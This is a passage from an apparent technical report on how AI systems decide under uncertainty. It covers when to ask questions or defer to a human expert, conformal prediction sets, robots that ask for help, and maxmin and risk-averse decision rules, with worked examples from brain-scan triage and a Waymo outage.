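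The ride-planning task also shows a problem with valuing one question at a time, as Dong and colleagues do. Knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the records. But once the agent knew the other hidden facts, not knowing about the limit could make even its safest plan 14% worse than the best one. An agent that looks only one question ahead could easily skip asking about the limit.

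People's answers are also often incomplete, so an agent that expects complete answers will overestimate the value of asking. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Tang and colleagues therefore built a simulated operator that matches human replies more closely.

### When to hand the case to a person

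Deferring to a person makes sense when their expected loss on the case, plus the cost of their time, is lower than the system's expected loss. The system's confidence helps estimate only its own expected loss, so deciding whether to defer also requires estimates of the other two quantities.

The two earlier scans, one sharp with a faint smudge and one blurred, each left a 10% chance of a bleed, and the program's best action on either has an expected loss of 0.9. If a radiologist detects 95% of bleeds and clears 95% of healthy patients on scans like the sharp one, the radiologist's expected loss is 0.14. Adding 0.2 for the radiologist's time brings the expected loss from deferring to 0.34, so the program should defer. On the blurred scan, the radiologist can see no more than the program and would also raise the alarm. Deferring then has an expected loss of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the program should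 raise the alarm itself. No cut-off on the program's confidence can produce both decisions, because its confidence is the same on both scans.

*Learning to defer* trains a system to make this comparison. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard method, which needs training cases with both the true answer and an expert's answer. The network has one output for each class and one for "defer". On every case, training raises the score of the true class. If the expert was right, it also raises the score for "defer". After training, the system defers when "defer" has the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. The basic version treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't account for the expert's time.

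### Where deferral breaks down

Standard learning to defer estimates the expert's accuracy from training data, but people's accuracy changes. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system also uses the expert's recent record, and it did better than standard learning to defer in simulations with experts whose accuracy drifted. However, the system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from cases it has deferred, and only if somebody later checks the answer.

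Deferral also changes which cases the expert sees. Suppose a radiologist is right on 98% of easy scans and 80% of hard ones, and 90% of scans are easy. The radiologist's overall accuracy is 96%. If the program handles the easy scans and defers the hard ones, the radiologist's accuracy on the deferred scans is 80%, and a hospital that planned around 96% would get five times as many errors on those scans as it expected.

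A second reader helps less if both readers make the same mistakes. If a program and a radiologist each miss 5% of bleeds independently, together they miss 0.25%. If the radiologist misses half of the bleeds that the program misses, together they miss 2.5%, ten times as many. Böttcher and Felder assume independent errors when they combine medical tests, as is common in their field, but acknowledge that real results may be correlated. A hospital can check for shared mistakes by measuring the radiologist's accuracy on cases the program got wrong.

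Reviewers can also have too much to do. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best cut-off for deferring depends on the length of the queue, because each new case delays those behind it. Suppose each waiting case adds a loss of 0.02 per minute, and the reviewer has an even chance of finishing one each minute. By their formula for clearing a queue, deferring a case adds a waiting loss of 0.04 if the queue is empty and 0.40 if nine cases are already waiting. If the review itself adds 0.2, the totals are 0.24 and 0.60, so a case on which the system's expected loss is 0.5 is worth deferring to the empty queue but not to the long one. Later arrivals would raise both totals.

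Their algorithm also has to estimate the model's reliability during use, and it learns the correct answer only for the cases it defers. If chance made the model look too accurate early on, the algorithm could stop deferring similar cases and would never get the data to correct its estimate. It therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. The algorithm also assumes that the experts are always right, which the evidence on tired radiologists contradicts.

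Deferring can cause delays when too many requests arrive at once, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

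Each request may have been sensible on its own, but one event made many cars uncertain at once, so the average number of requests was a poor guide to how many staff Waymo needed. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some cars were also blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

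### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A model may answer a valid question incorrectly, or it may answer a question that has no correct answer, such as "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" (He won only one.) In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (July 2026), Wagner found that ordinary confidence scores mostly detect the first problem and miss the second.

Wagner tested five open-weight models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Scores based on the answer's token probabilities predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. Probes of the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

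That last result is less impressive because a simple classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test with real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, but they still did better than confidence, which was close to chance at 0.50 to 0.58.

The study then allowed a model to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most 50% of its wrong answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single confidence threshold that met both limits let through 5 of the test set's 16 correct answers (31%). Separate thresholds for confidence and answerability let through 12 (75%), and a single score that combined both signals let through 13. With so few correct answers, the exact percentages mean little. The improvement came from having both kinds of information, though separate thresholds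 let a developer limit each kind of failure separately.

The distinction also affects what the system should do instead of answering. A model that lacks a fact can look it up, but if the question contains a false assumption, the model should correct the user. Simply telling models to look for false assumptions worked badly. Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner used the probe to choose which questions came with that instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%.

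### Is abstaining the safe choice?

Abstaining keeps a system from making a mistake of its own, but how safe it is depends on what happens to the case next. If the scan-reading program declines to judge a scan with a 40% chance of a bleed, and the scan stays in the queue, the expected loss is 7.6, the same as if the program had decided to wait.

Suppose that a referral incurs a loss of 0.2 and the radiologist is always right, but the delay adds a loss of *d* if there is a bleed. Referring the scan then has an expected loss of 0.2 + *p* · *d*.

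| Cost of delay if there is a bleed | Refer if the chance of a bleed is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% and 80% |
| 3 | 1.3% and 20% |
| 7 | 1.7% and 10% |
| 15 | never |

With a delay cost of 3, the program should raise an alarm immediately for a scan with a 40% chance of a bleed, even though a perfect radiologist is available. With a delay cost of 15, it should never refer a scan to the radiologist, even when its prediction is very uncertain.

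Doctors already reason this way. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever alone justifies treating a child, because the disease can kill and the treatment is fairly cheap. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* similarly notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the threshold for treatment changes with the patient's condition.

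Asking which actions can be undone often helps more. If a radiologist can cancel a false alarm early, reducing its loss from 1 to 0.3, the alarm threshold falls from 5% to 1.6%. If the alarm led straight to brain surgery, and needless surgery carried a loss of 10, the threshold would be 34%. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm on weak evidence and still require much stronger evidence before operating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes the same contrast between malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, and suspected lung cancer, where they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

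After an irreversible action, the system also can't use what it learns later to make a better choice, which is a reason to delay in addition to the direct harm a mistake could do. But waiting can be irreversible too. An hour's wait does little harm if a patient has no bleed, but may cause permanent damage if they do.

Simeone lists "safe" actions separately from abstention. A safe action guarantees an acceptable result in every state the system considers possible, even if the result is never the best one. Stopping a self-driving car in an intersection is a way of abstaining from driving on, but it is not safe in this sense, whereas parking at the roadside often is. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo eventually paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

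## Prediction sets and the choices they support

To find a safe action, a system needs a list of the states it treats as possible, called a *prediction set*. The set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true state. *Conformal prediction* builds sets with a chosen coverage from almost any model, even one with badly calibrated probabilities.

### How conformal prediction works

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual version. For 90% coverage, it works like this:

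1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model didn't train on, for example 99 scans.
2. Give each case a score that is higher the worse the model did. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true state. If the model gave a 30% chance of a bleed to a scan that showed one, the score is 0.7.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut. With *n* cases, it is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 scans, that is the 90th smallest.
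4. For a new scan, score each possible state as if it were the true one, and admit every state that scores no higher than the cut.

If the cut is 0.7, the set includes every state with a probability of at least 30%. A scan with a 10% chance of a bleed gets the set {no bleed}, a scan with a 40% chance gets both states, and one with an 85% chance gets {bleed}. With a cut of 0.4, a scan with a 50% chance would get an empty set, so engineers commonly require the set to contain at least one state.

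The new scan's true state also has a score, which makes 100 in total. If the new scan is the same kind of case as the other 99, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true state.

This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a worse model produces larger sets. But high coverage requires enough cases. For 99.5% coverage, 99 scans are too few, because the formula uses the 100th smallest score and there are only 99. Every prediction set must then include every state. Avoiding this requires at least 199 scans.

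### Coverage on average and coverage for one patient

The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this assumption. Hullman and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to the most relevant held-out cases, or that adjust the cutoff after recent misses.

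Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 scans the hospital might have collected. With the 99 it has, the true coverage will typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. Halving that error takes about four times as many scans.

The 90% is also an average over patients. In the Würzburg study, a program that always answered {no bleed} would have covered the true state on 89.4% of scans, but on none of the 314 scans with a bleed. So a doctor who sees a "90% set" for one patient can't conclude that this patient has a 90% chance of being in one of the listed states.

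Hullman and colleagues note that some medical papers nevertheless describe conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. They cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Methods can guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, but this takes more data.

### Guaranteeing a utility

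Some decision makers care more about a result they can count on than about the average result. The *value at risk* of an action, at a risk level of 10%, is the highest utility that the action has at least a 90% chance of reaching. It does not depend on how bad the remaining 10% of outcomes are, unlike *conditional value at risk*, which is the average utility of those outcomes.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that an agent that wants the highest value at risk can work from prediction sets and lose nothing. Simeone gives a short proof for an agent that knows the true probabilities:

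1. Take any set that contains the true state with at least 90% probability. Choose the action with the best worst case, meaning the one whose lowest utility within the set is highest.
2. Whenever the true state is in the set, the agent gets at least that utility. This happens at least 90% of the time, so the action's value at risk is at least as high as its worst case in the set.
3. Now take the action with the highest value at risk, and build a set from all the states in which it does at least that well. By the definition of value at risk, this set has at least 90% coverage.
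4. Within this set, the action's worst case equals its value at risk. By step 2, no other action can have a better worst case there, since its value at risk would then be higher too. Choosing the best worst case therefore leads to the best action.

The result depends on choosing the set with the utilities in mind. Kiyani and colleagues use these utilities for decisions based on chest X-rays:

| True state | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
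|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a prediction set must have at least 90% coverage, and a patient has a 46% chance of pneumonia, 40% of COVID-19, 8% of being normal and 6% of lung opacity. The three most likely states have 94% coverage, and ordering more tests has the highest worst-case utility among them, 4. Replacing "normal" with "lung opacity" lowers the coverage to 92% but raises the worst-case utility of more tests to 7. With other utilities, choosing the three most likely states could also lead to a worse action.

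In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm designs the sets using a model's estimates, then uses held-out cases to guarantee coverage on average. Because only the average has to reach 90%, the algorithm gives less coverage to cases where certainty would reduce utility the most. This design means that a patient who is hard to diagnose may get a set with much less than 90% coverage.

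In a test on real chest X-rays, a program that maximised expected utility using calibrated probabilities took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The set-based rule, with 98% coverage, reduced this to under 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

This is weaker evidence against maximising expected utility than it seems. In the table, doing nothing for a patient with COVID-19 scores 8 points lower than ordering tests, while testing a healthy patient scores 6 points lower than doing nothing. If these are the only two possible states, the program should do nothing whenever the chance of COVID-19 is below 43%. A hospital that finds this unacceptable probably thinks a missed case is much worse than the table implies, and it could correct the table.

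### Why a coverage level is not a decision threshold

If the probability of a bleed is 8%, a 90% prediction set may contain only "no bleed", which has a probability of 92%. Within that set, waiting has a loss of 0 and the alarm has a loss of 1, so waiting is the better choice under the worst-case rule. But waiting has a higher expected loss, 1.52 compared with 0.92 for the alarm. The rule would still favor waiting if a missed bleed had a loss of 19,000 instead of 19, because the set excludes the possibility of a bleed.

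Raising the coverage to 95% solves the problem for this scan, because "no bleed" alone no longer reaches the required coverage. The set then contains both states, and raising the alarm has the better worst case. If every scan's set has 95% coverage for that scan and is as small as possible, the worst-case rule makes the same decisions as the 5% alarm threshold. This works only because the coverage level was chosen to fit the relative harms of a missed bleed and a false alarm. A hospital with a 20% threshold would need sets with 80% coverage.

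The 95% coverage of conformal sets is an average over scans, so even then the sets don't match the threshold. If 95% coverage gives a cutoff of 0.7, every scan with less than a 30% chance of a bleed gets the set {no bleed}, and the program waits.

### What is coverage good for?

Hullman and colleagues object more generally that coverage has no clear link to a decision maker's goals. Unlike a calibrated probability, a prediction set doesn't show which of the outcomes in it are more likely, so someone who wants the best average result has no single correct way to use it. With the running example's costs, the set {no bleed} could mean a 1% chance of a bleed, in which case the hospital should wait, or a 9% chance, in which case it should raise the alarm.

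People may also use the same set in different ways. Some check whether it contains the diagnosis they already had in mind, while others consider only the diagnoses it lists. In one interview study, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. This report discusses trials of how sets affect people's decisions alongside other ways of reporting uncertainty.

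One solution is to record how often scans with the set {no bleed} turn out to show a bleed, and compare that rate with the alarm threshold. This works well, but the hospital is then using the set as a rough label for a probability and doesn't directly use the coverage guarantee to decide.

Kiyani and colleagues' result partly answers the objection, since it gives coverage a precise use for people who want a utility guaranteed with high probability. Hullman and colleagues accept this, and think such caution may be reasonable in medicine. But value at risk doesn't account for how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are, and most hospitals would care about that, so it seems a poor description of what they want.

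Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets but return to expected loss. They consider every probability distribution that gives the set at least its promised coverage (an example of a *credal set*), and choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them. For a miss rate of α, that loss is

L_in + α · max(0, L_out − L_in),

where L_in is the action's largest loss inside the set and L_out is its largest loss outside it. With α = 0.1 and the set {no bleed}, waiting scores 0 + 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 and the alarm scores 1. The rule is now to raise the alarm, which agrees with the expected losses at 8%.

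But the rule treats every scan with the set {no bleed} as if it could have a 10% chance of a bleed, even if the model's estimate is 0.1%. Raising the alarm also scores better for the other two possible sets, so a hospital using sets with 90% coverage would raise it for every scan. The hospital could wait on some scans only if the miss rate were below 1/19, or about 5.3%. With these penalties for errors, 90% coverage is therefore too low to be useful, which readers couldn't tell from the coverage figure without the formula.

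Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for prediction sets with coverage guaranteed in each case, but test it on sets with the usual guarantee of average coverage. With losses based on the X-ray table, the rule performed much like Kiyani and colleagues' method. When Wang and Dobriban multiplied the losses for the worst mistakes by ten, Kiyani and colleagues' method did much worse as the permitted miss rate rose, while the new rule remained stable and almost never made those mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of a program that acted on calibrated probabilities. For someone who wants a low average loss, sets therefore seem most useful when there are no trustworthy probabilities to act on.

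Another difficulty arises when the action changes the outcome, as a treatment does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers a separate set of likely outcomes for each action and examines what guarantee would justify choosing the action with the best worst case. Coverage of 90% for each action isn't enough. With two treatments, each set could miss the true outcome for a different 10% of patients, and a set that misses may make its treatment look better because it leaves out the bad outcome. If the rule chose the treatment with the wrong set in every such case, the chosen set would be wrong for 20% of patients.

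### Robots that ask for help

A prediction set can also determine when a system should ask a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known example, KnowNo, a robot planner from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

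KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then uses the model's probabilities for the five answer letters as scores to form a set of options. The robot carries out the option if the set contains only one, and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

With 85% coverage, the robot should choose correctly in at least 85% of situations. If the person answers correctly, the robot can go wrong only when the right option is missing from the set. In tasks with several steps, each step depends on what the robot did before, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. This deals with dependence between steps, but new tasks must still resemble the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues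 consider exchangeability less plausible for sequences of actions in general.

In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, needed help in 81% of trials to match that success rate. When the researchers replaced KnowNo's language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that favoured certain answer letters, the planner still met the target, choosing correctly 87% of the time, but needed help in 86% of trials.

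The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because choosing the right plan doesn't ensure that the robot can carry it out. KnowNo also has the robot ask for help whenever two options remain, whether a mistake would mean fetching the wrong drink or starting a fire. Later research has tried to address both limitations and reduce the number of questions.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller prediction sets, which substantially reduced how often a robot asked for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out every plan. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and uses a language model to compare descriptions of the results with the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". If that is the only option in the set, the robot asks a person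 to guide its arm and later learns from the correction.

The model's raw probabilities were too confident for this to work well. When told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", the model might not account for left-handed users, particularly if all ten movements led to the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is, then evaluate the movements under each meaning and average the results. This method gave at least 85% coverage with fewer unnecessary questions than the alternatives they tried.

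When the robot placed a cup in a bin, people had to intervene for 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. The difference was only one percentage point on a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, and each comparison used just 40 trials.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, estimate uncertainty without relying on the model's own confidence. Their system identifies the object a user means, for example by telling disinfectant from hairspray. It looks up similar images and instructions in a held-out collection and estimates the chance of an error from how often the model was right on those. If there are few similar cases, it reports high epistemic uncertainty. Conformal sets built from these estimates gave better results than KnowNo at every limit on the number of questions.

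Zhang and colleagues also built a planner that doesn't use prediction sets. It weighs the value of the information a question would provide against a penalty for asking, and compares asking with picking up an object or moving an obstacle. If its utilities reflect how much a mistake would matter, it can ask about a bottle that might be disinfectant but choose between two similar cups without asking.

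## When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

A forecast of 4% may be based on thousands of similar scans, or it may be little more than a guess. Expected utility treats both forecasts alike. Many people think it shouldn't, and some decision rules take into account how well supported a probability is.

### Ellsberg's urns

Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also contains 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown mix. A person names a colour and an urn, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't care which colour they name, but they would rather draw from urn A.

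No probabilities for urn B can explain a preference for urn A when betting on either color. Someone who prefers to bet on black in urn A must think black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. If they also prefer urn A when betting on red, they must think the same of red, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and don't want to change. Even Savage, whose axioms rule out this pattern, once chose this way.

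Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think people who avoid bets with unknown odds are misapplying a sensible habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on an urn with unknown contents may have filled it to their own advantage, so suspicion is reasonable. They think the same suspicion is a mistake in an experiment where nobody can manipulate the odds.

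### Planning for the worst probability

A *credal set* is the set of probability distributions that a decision maker treats as plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. For urn B, one member might think 40% of the balls are black and another might think 60% are.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed the best-known rule for acting on such a set. The *maxmin* rule gives each action the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set *C* assigns to it,

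V(a) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(s, a),

and chooses the action with the highest V. If utility is measured in dollars and the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour there has a value of $40. A bet on urn A has a value of $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also identified the preferences that lead to this rule. Besides some standard conditions, such as a consistent ranking of all the options, they require two things:

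- *Uncertainty aversion.* Someone who is indifferent between two gambles never objects to a mixture of them. For example, a person could toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in urn B. This gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture can be better than either bet alone.
- *Certainty independence.* Mixing two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers. The usual condition demands this for mixtures with any gamble, which rules out hedging of the kind just described.

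They proved that a person who meets all the conditions chooses as if applying maxmin to some credal set. The person's choices determine the set, much as choices determine a single probability distribution in Savage's theory.

### The scan reader with a range

Suppose the scan reader moves to a new hospital, where nobody yet knows how common bleeds are. It receives a scan that is 0.35 times as likely to come from a patient with a bleed as from one without. If 10.6% of the hospital's scans show a bleed, as in Würzburg, Bayes' rule gives this patient a 4% chance of one. But the chance is 2% if only 5.5% of the hospital's scans show a bleed, and 12% if 28% do. The expected costs are:

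| | 2% chance | 4% chance (best estimate) | 12% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Wait | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2.28 |

Waiting is better under the best estimate of the probabilities. But the worst-case expected loss is 2.28 for waiting and 0.98 for the alarm, so the maxmin rule selects the alarm.

Under maxmin, the program would do slightly better still by acting at random. If it raised the alarm for 95% of such scans and waited on the rest, its expected cost would be 0.95 whatever the chance of a bleed. Simeone points out that robust rules can therefore be inconsistent, since two identical scans may be treated differently. Few hospitals would accept that inconsistency to reduce the expected cost by 0.03 per scan.

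### A guarantee from limited data

Even a decision maker who doesn't mind unknown odds has a statistical reason for caution. Suppose 40 of 1,000 earlier scans like this one showed a bleed, so waiting has an estimated loss of 0.76. The true rate is about as likely to be above 4% as below it. Simeone shows that with plenty of data, the utility of a given action is worse than estimated about half the time. Choosing the action with the best estimate tends to make this worse, because it favours actions whose estimates are too optimistic.

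*Distributionally robust optimisation* applies maxmin to a credal set built from data. The set contains every distribution within some distance of the observed frequencies. The engineer makes that distance large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Whenever the set contains the true distribution, the chosen action's true expected utility is at least as high as its worst expected utility in the set, so this lower bound holds with at least 95% probability.

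For two states and *n* earlier cases, one simple formula for the distance is

r = √((2 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the set misses the truth. With 1,000 scans and δ = 5%, *r* is 4.7 percentage points, so the chance of a bleed could be anything from 0% to 8.7%. The rule chooses the alarm and guarantees an expected cost of at most 1, which is no help because a false alarm never costs more than 1. With the same 4% frequency, the rule would choose to wait only after about 18,000 scans. Tighter formulas need fewer, but a guarantee that holds for any distribution near the data is always somewhat pessimistic.

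If future patients may differ from earlier ones, as at the new hospital, the engineer can enlarge the set to include changes that seem plausible, but then has to judge how large those changes might be.

### Wait or raise the alarm?

The argument for waiting is that the 4% already accounts for the range. If the hospital gives the 2% figure a weight of 80% and the 12% figure a weight of 20%, the average is 4%, and the expected cost depends only on that average. The alarm becomes the better choice only if the hospital gives the 12% figure a weight of more than 30%. Maxmin doesn't use these weights. It also evaluates waiting with a 12% chance of a bleed and the alarm with a 2% chance, although the chance can't be both.

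The argument for the alarm is that a wrong estimate affects every scan. If 1,000 such scans arrive and the true chance is 12%, the expected loss is 2,280 from waiting on all of them and 880 from raising the alarm. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is 380 from waiting and 980 from the alarm. Waiting could do worse than the better policy by 1,400, while the alarm could do worse by only 600. The usual long-run defence of expected utility doesn't help, because errors with a common cause don't average out.

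Ellsberg proposed a compromise that weights the best estimate by the decision maker's confidence in it and gives the worst case the remaining weight. With these figures, the hospital should wait only if that confidence is above about 87%.

When the two rules disagree, it helps to look for another action that is best under both. The perfect test from the earlier example has a loss of 0.2 whatever the chance of a bleed, so it is the best choice for this scan under either rule. The hospital could also check a few hundred scans to find out how common bleeds are, which would probably narrow the range considerably.

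### Does maxmin refuse free information?

Critics object that maxmin can make people abandon their own plans and avoid learning things. A version of Ellsberg's second example shows how. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or black in an unknown mix. A person can win $100 by betting on "green or black" or on "red or black".

1. "Green or black" covers exactly 60 balls, so its value is $67. "Red or black" might cover only the 30 red balls, so its worst-case value is $33. Maxmin chooses "green or black".
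2. Someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't black. The choice is now between green and red. There may be no green balls, so the worst-case value of green is $0. The chance of red is at least one in three, so its worst-case value is $33. The person now wants to switch to red.
3. Someone who foresees this knows that hearing the announcement will replace a plan worth $67 with one worth $33. By the maxmin rule, they should pay up to $33 not to hear it.

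A person who maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information in a problem like this, because they can always ignore it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an example about sunk costs to show that sticking to the original plan also causes trouble. Suppose the person can first buy insurance that pays $100 if the ball is black. Without it, they would plan to bet on red, whose chance is known. With it, they would plan to bet on green, because green and the insurance together cover exactly 60 balls. If the ball turns out not to be black, the insurance is worthless, yet someone who keeps to these plans still bets on green if they bought it and on red if they didn't.

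*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) explains the reversal by imagining that an opponent picks the distribution. If the opponent has to fill the urn before the draw, they can't reduce the chance of "green or black", but if they can wait for the announcement, they can respond to a bet on green by leaving out the green balls. After the announcement, the person is therefore playing a different game against a better-informed opponent. This explains the behaviour but justifies it only if such an opponent is realistic. A fraudster may well adapt to what a bank's software has just learned, but the share of patients with a bleed doesn't change in response to a hospital's plans.

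In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people can refuse information because of ordinary trade-offs that arise when probabilities are unknown. In the urn example, the announcement does have a drawback, because it leads the person to abandon a plan they prefer.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the example assumes too much about what the person expects to hear. They might also have expected to learn the exact colour, or nothing, and a plan made for those possibilities needn't match a choice made after hearing "not black". Hill shows that people reject information only when it would compromise other information they expected to get. If they expect to hear only "black" or "not black", consistency requires a *rectangular* credal set. Such a set includes every combination of a plausible chance for each announcement with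 a plausible set of chances after it.

Rectangular sets prevent reversals, but they can be very pessimistic. In the urn example, one plausible mix has no black balls. In another, all the balls that aren't black are red. Combining the two gives an urn with only red balls, which the person knows is impossible. With that urn in the set, "green or black" has a worst-case value of $0, so the person chooses "red or black" from the start and never needs to switch. Engineers who design a system for a known sequence of observations may be willing to disregard a known fact to get this consistency.

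Maxmin can also go wrong when applied to decisions one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. If the chance of heads could be anything, a maxmin agent refuses each bet on its own, although accepting both guarantees $5. The philosopher Adam Elga used such a case to argue against imprecise probabilities altogether, but later acknowledged that some decision rules avoid the problem. A maxmin agent that looks ahead accepts the first bet because it predicts that it will also accept the second.

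### Where does the range come from?

With a range of 2% to 5%, the scan reader would wait. If the top of the range were above about 5.2%, it would raise the alarm, however unlikely that figure was. The decision can therefore depend on whether an engineer chose a 95% or a 99% guarantee. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't help the engineer choose, because it derives the set of probabilities from preferences a person already has.

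Defenders reply that a single probability is arbitrary too, since nobody can say why the chance of some amount of global warming should be 0.75 and not 0.7497. A data-based range at least has a stated chance of missing the truth. Hill (2018) defends another option, in which confidence in one's beliefs directly affects the decision. For a hospital, it is probably most useful to report how the action changes with the range. Doctors can then discuss whether a chance above 5.2% is credible, which is easier than agreeing on a complete set of distributions.

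### When some failures are much worse than others

Maxmin ranks actions by their worst average result, but a decision maker may also care about the worst individual outcomes within that average. One measure of these is *conditional value at risk*, the average result in the worst fraction α of cases.

If a scan has a known 4% chance of a bleed and α is 10%, the worst tenth of cases when the program waits consists of the 4% with a missed bleed, each with a loss of 19, and another 6% with no loss. The average loss in that tenth is 0.04 × 19 / 0.1 = 7.6. When the program raises the alarm, the worst tenth of cases are all false alarms, with an average loss of 1. Raising the alarm therefore minimises conditional value at risk, whereas waiting minimises value at risk, which doesn't depend on how large the losses in the worst tenth are.

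Simeone shows that conditional value at risk is also a maxmin rule. Its credal set contains every distribution in which each state is at most 1/α times as likely as originally estimated. With α at 10%, the chance of a bleed can rise from 4% to 40%, which again gives 0.4 × 19 = 7.6. Concern about severe outcomes and doubt about the probabilities therefore lead to the same calculation.

Applying this rule to single scans would lower the alarm threshold from 5% to about 0.5%, which seems excessive if the loss of 19 assigned to a missed bleed already reflects how bad it is. The measure is more useful for comparing whole systems. For example, two programs might each fail on 5% of scans, with an average loss of 10 per failure. Every failure of the first program has a loss of 10, while four-fifths of the second program's failures have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 42. Despite the equal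 averages, the loss per scan in the worst 1% of scans is 42 for the second program and 10 for the first.

### When the model may be wrong

Ranges based on data are little help with catastrophes that have never happened. Their probabilities come from theoretical arguments, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

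P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

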